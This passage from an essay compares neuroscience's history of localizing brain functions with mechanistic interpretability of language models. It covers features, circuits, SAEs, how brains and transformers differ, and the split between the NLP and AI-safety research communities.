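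Neuroscientists also had more than one reason for moving from single cells to populations. They had discovered cells with mixed selectivity, but He, Achterberg and colleagues link the move to better recording methods as well. Physiologists had concentrated on single cells partly because they could record only one or a few at a time. Interpretability researchers could always record every neuron at once, so better recording cannot explain why they turned from neurons to features.

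The claim that features correspond to single cells is the weakest part of the comparison. Zou and colleagues put features in the same category as neurons, but He, Achterberg and colleagues cite Bricken and colleagues' dictionary of features as interpretability's own move from single neurons to groups. Both can be right. Feature-based interpretability is Hopfieldian about representations, because a feature is a pattern over many neurons. But it is Sherringtonian about computation, because an attribution graph joins features by weighted connections, as a Sherringtonian would join cells. If neuroscience's experience is evidence against any part of this approach, it is stronger evidence against the graphs than against the dictionaries.

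Barack and Krakauer argue that if only single nodes can have meaning, a brain needs either one node for the thought that snow is white, which is hard to believe, or separate nodes for "snow" and "white", in which case nothing represents the whole thought. This objection has much less force against features in a model than against single cells, because features add up in the same residual stream, so later layers can read their sum as a whole. However, addition alone doesn't record which thing is white.

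### What brains and transformers do not share

The remaining premise is that models are like brains in the ways that matter. Several obvious differences make localization easier to test without making it more likely. Researchers can read every weight and activation in a model, repeat an ablation exactly, and copy the model as often as they like. If a function is localized, they should be able to find it sooner than a neurologist could.

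Retraining also lets researchers ask why a function is localised. Katharina Dobs and her colleagues trained a network to recognise 450 types of object and the faces of 1,700 celebrities. Disabling certain units harmed its recognition of either faces or objects, but not both. They then trained it on food, expecting no such separation because nobody had found a food area in the brain, but food recognition also came to depend on separate units. Other teams have since found areas in the human brain that specialise in food.

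This result strongly supports the comparison, because the network split up its processing much as the brain does even though nothing in its design was meant to favour faces or food. Andrew Lampinen, a cognitive psychologist at Google DeepMind, thinks that data and training affect what a network represents more than its architecture does. If he is right, brains and models that do similar tasks may represent things in similar ways.

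Models have less reason than brains to spread their work across many units, because brains have to cope with noise. The same nerve cell can fire differently each time an animal sees the same thing. Averaging over 100 cells with independent noise cuts the error to a tenth, so a brain gains by giving many cells the same job. A language model's activations are practically the same every time it processes the same text, so it doesn't need copies for this purpose. But models have backup components even when trained without dropout, so noise cannot be the only reason for redundancy. Another difference is that developers can train a model to be more localized, as OpenAI did with its sparse transformers.

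Wiring is a bigger problem for the comparison. Long nerve fibres take up space and energy, so the brain benefits from keeping cells that work together close together. This is partly why a small stroke can abolish one ability and spare the rest. In a transformer, a connection takes the same resources whichever neurons it joins. Swapping the first and last neurons of an MLP layer, along with their weights, would not change the model's behaviour. The order of neurons within a layer is arbitrary, so there is nothing like a patch of cortex to find. Some researchers assign spatial positions to the neurons in artificial networks to encourage such patches, but neurons in ordinary language models have no such positions.

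The residual stream has even less anatomy. It has no natural axes, so a place in the stream can only be a direction or a group of directions. A transformer's layers and heads are its closest equivalent to brain anatomy. The layers have an order, and many studies find that earlier ones handle simpler properties of the input. He, Achterberg and colleagues add that learning in the brain may depend more on local signals than network training does, which could make the brain more modular.

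These differences weaken any inference from brain regions to regions of a model, but they don't make models less specialised. The units in Dobs's network performed separate functions, even though no pressure to keep connections short had grouped them together. Brains and models may therefore be similar in what they represent and which functions they separate, but not in where those functions are located.

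Neuroscientists who apply results from mice to humans can also point to the common descent of the two species. Marc Coutanche, writing in The Transmitter in November 2026, objected to calling artificial networks "model organisms" because they share no evolutionary history with animals. A comparison between brains and language models has to rest on the similarity of their tasks instead. That similarity may be enough to make a finding about the brain worth testing in a model, but not enough to predict the result.

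### Two communities with one subject

The comparison with neuroscience also extends to how the two fields developed. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) describes two groups of researchers who studied the insides of language models and for some time had little to do with each other. The older group came from natural language processing, the branch of computer science that deals with human language. From about 2016 it published studies of grammar in neural networks, using probes, attention patterns and single neurons. Its workshop, BlackBoxNLP, first met in 2018, and by 2020 interpretability had its own track at the main conference of the Association for Computational Linguistics.

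Olah introduced the term "mechanistic interpretability" that same year, in work on image networks. Most interpretability research on images then consisted of saliency maps, so circuits were new there. When his group turned to language models in 2021, others in that field were already pursuing similar aims. Many of the researchers who joined this work came from AI safety and did not know the older research. Saphra and Wiegreffe note that popular guides for newcomers often began their reading lists in 2021 or 2022. Even Zou and colleagues, who criticised the mechanistic approach, wrote in 2023 that the Hopfieldian view had no analogue in machine learning. Language researchers had by then been studying the geometry of word vectors for a decade.

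The separation hurt the research because lessons had to be learned twice. By 2019, language researchers had found that some probes seemed to extract more information from random vectors than from trained ones, and had begun to insist on better controls. Heap and colleagues published a similar warning about SAEs in 2025, more than a year after SAEs had become popular. Saphra and Wiegreffe see the same repetition in arguments about correlation and causation.

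By one count, the word "mechanistic" now has at least four meanings. Strictly, it describes research that finds the causal steps between a model's input and its output. More loosely, it covers any study of a model's internals, any work by the newer research community, or interpretability research in general. Researchers from the older tradition have started to use the label too, partly because it attracts attention and funding. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) argues that the field should examine such concepts more carefully. Their vagueness also has advantages, because people who disagree about what a feature is can still share dictionaries, software and conferences.

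This looks much like Star's account of localization, which people in different lines of work could use without agreeing on its details. Interpretability methods support one another in a similar way. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that their verbal descriptions mostly agreed with SAE features. Because both methods use the same activations, their agreement is better evidence about what those activations contain than about what the model does with them.

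But interpretability researchers have been less stubborn than the localizationists were. Few outsiders could repeat Ferrier's operations on monkeys, whereas anyone with a modest budget can download an open model and check a claim about its neurons. Researchers lost enthusiasm for SAEs within months of bad results, and Cammarata, who had helped make the original case for superposition, later argued against it. Researchers kept using the terms "features" and "circuits" through both changes, so this shared vocabulary seems to hold the community together better than any particular theory does.

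Localization also lasted because surgeons needed it. Their closest equivalent in interpretability is the auditor who examines a model before release. The auditors who traced Claude's Russian replies to faulty training data could confirm the diagnosis by reading the data, much as Godlee confirmed Bennett's by finding the tumour. They did not need to know whether neurons, features or whole states are the model's true units. Successful audits could therefore keep all three approaches in use for years without settling which is right.
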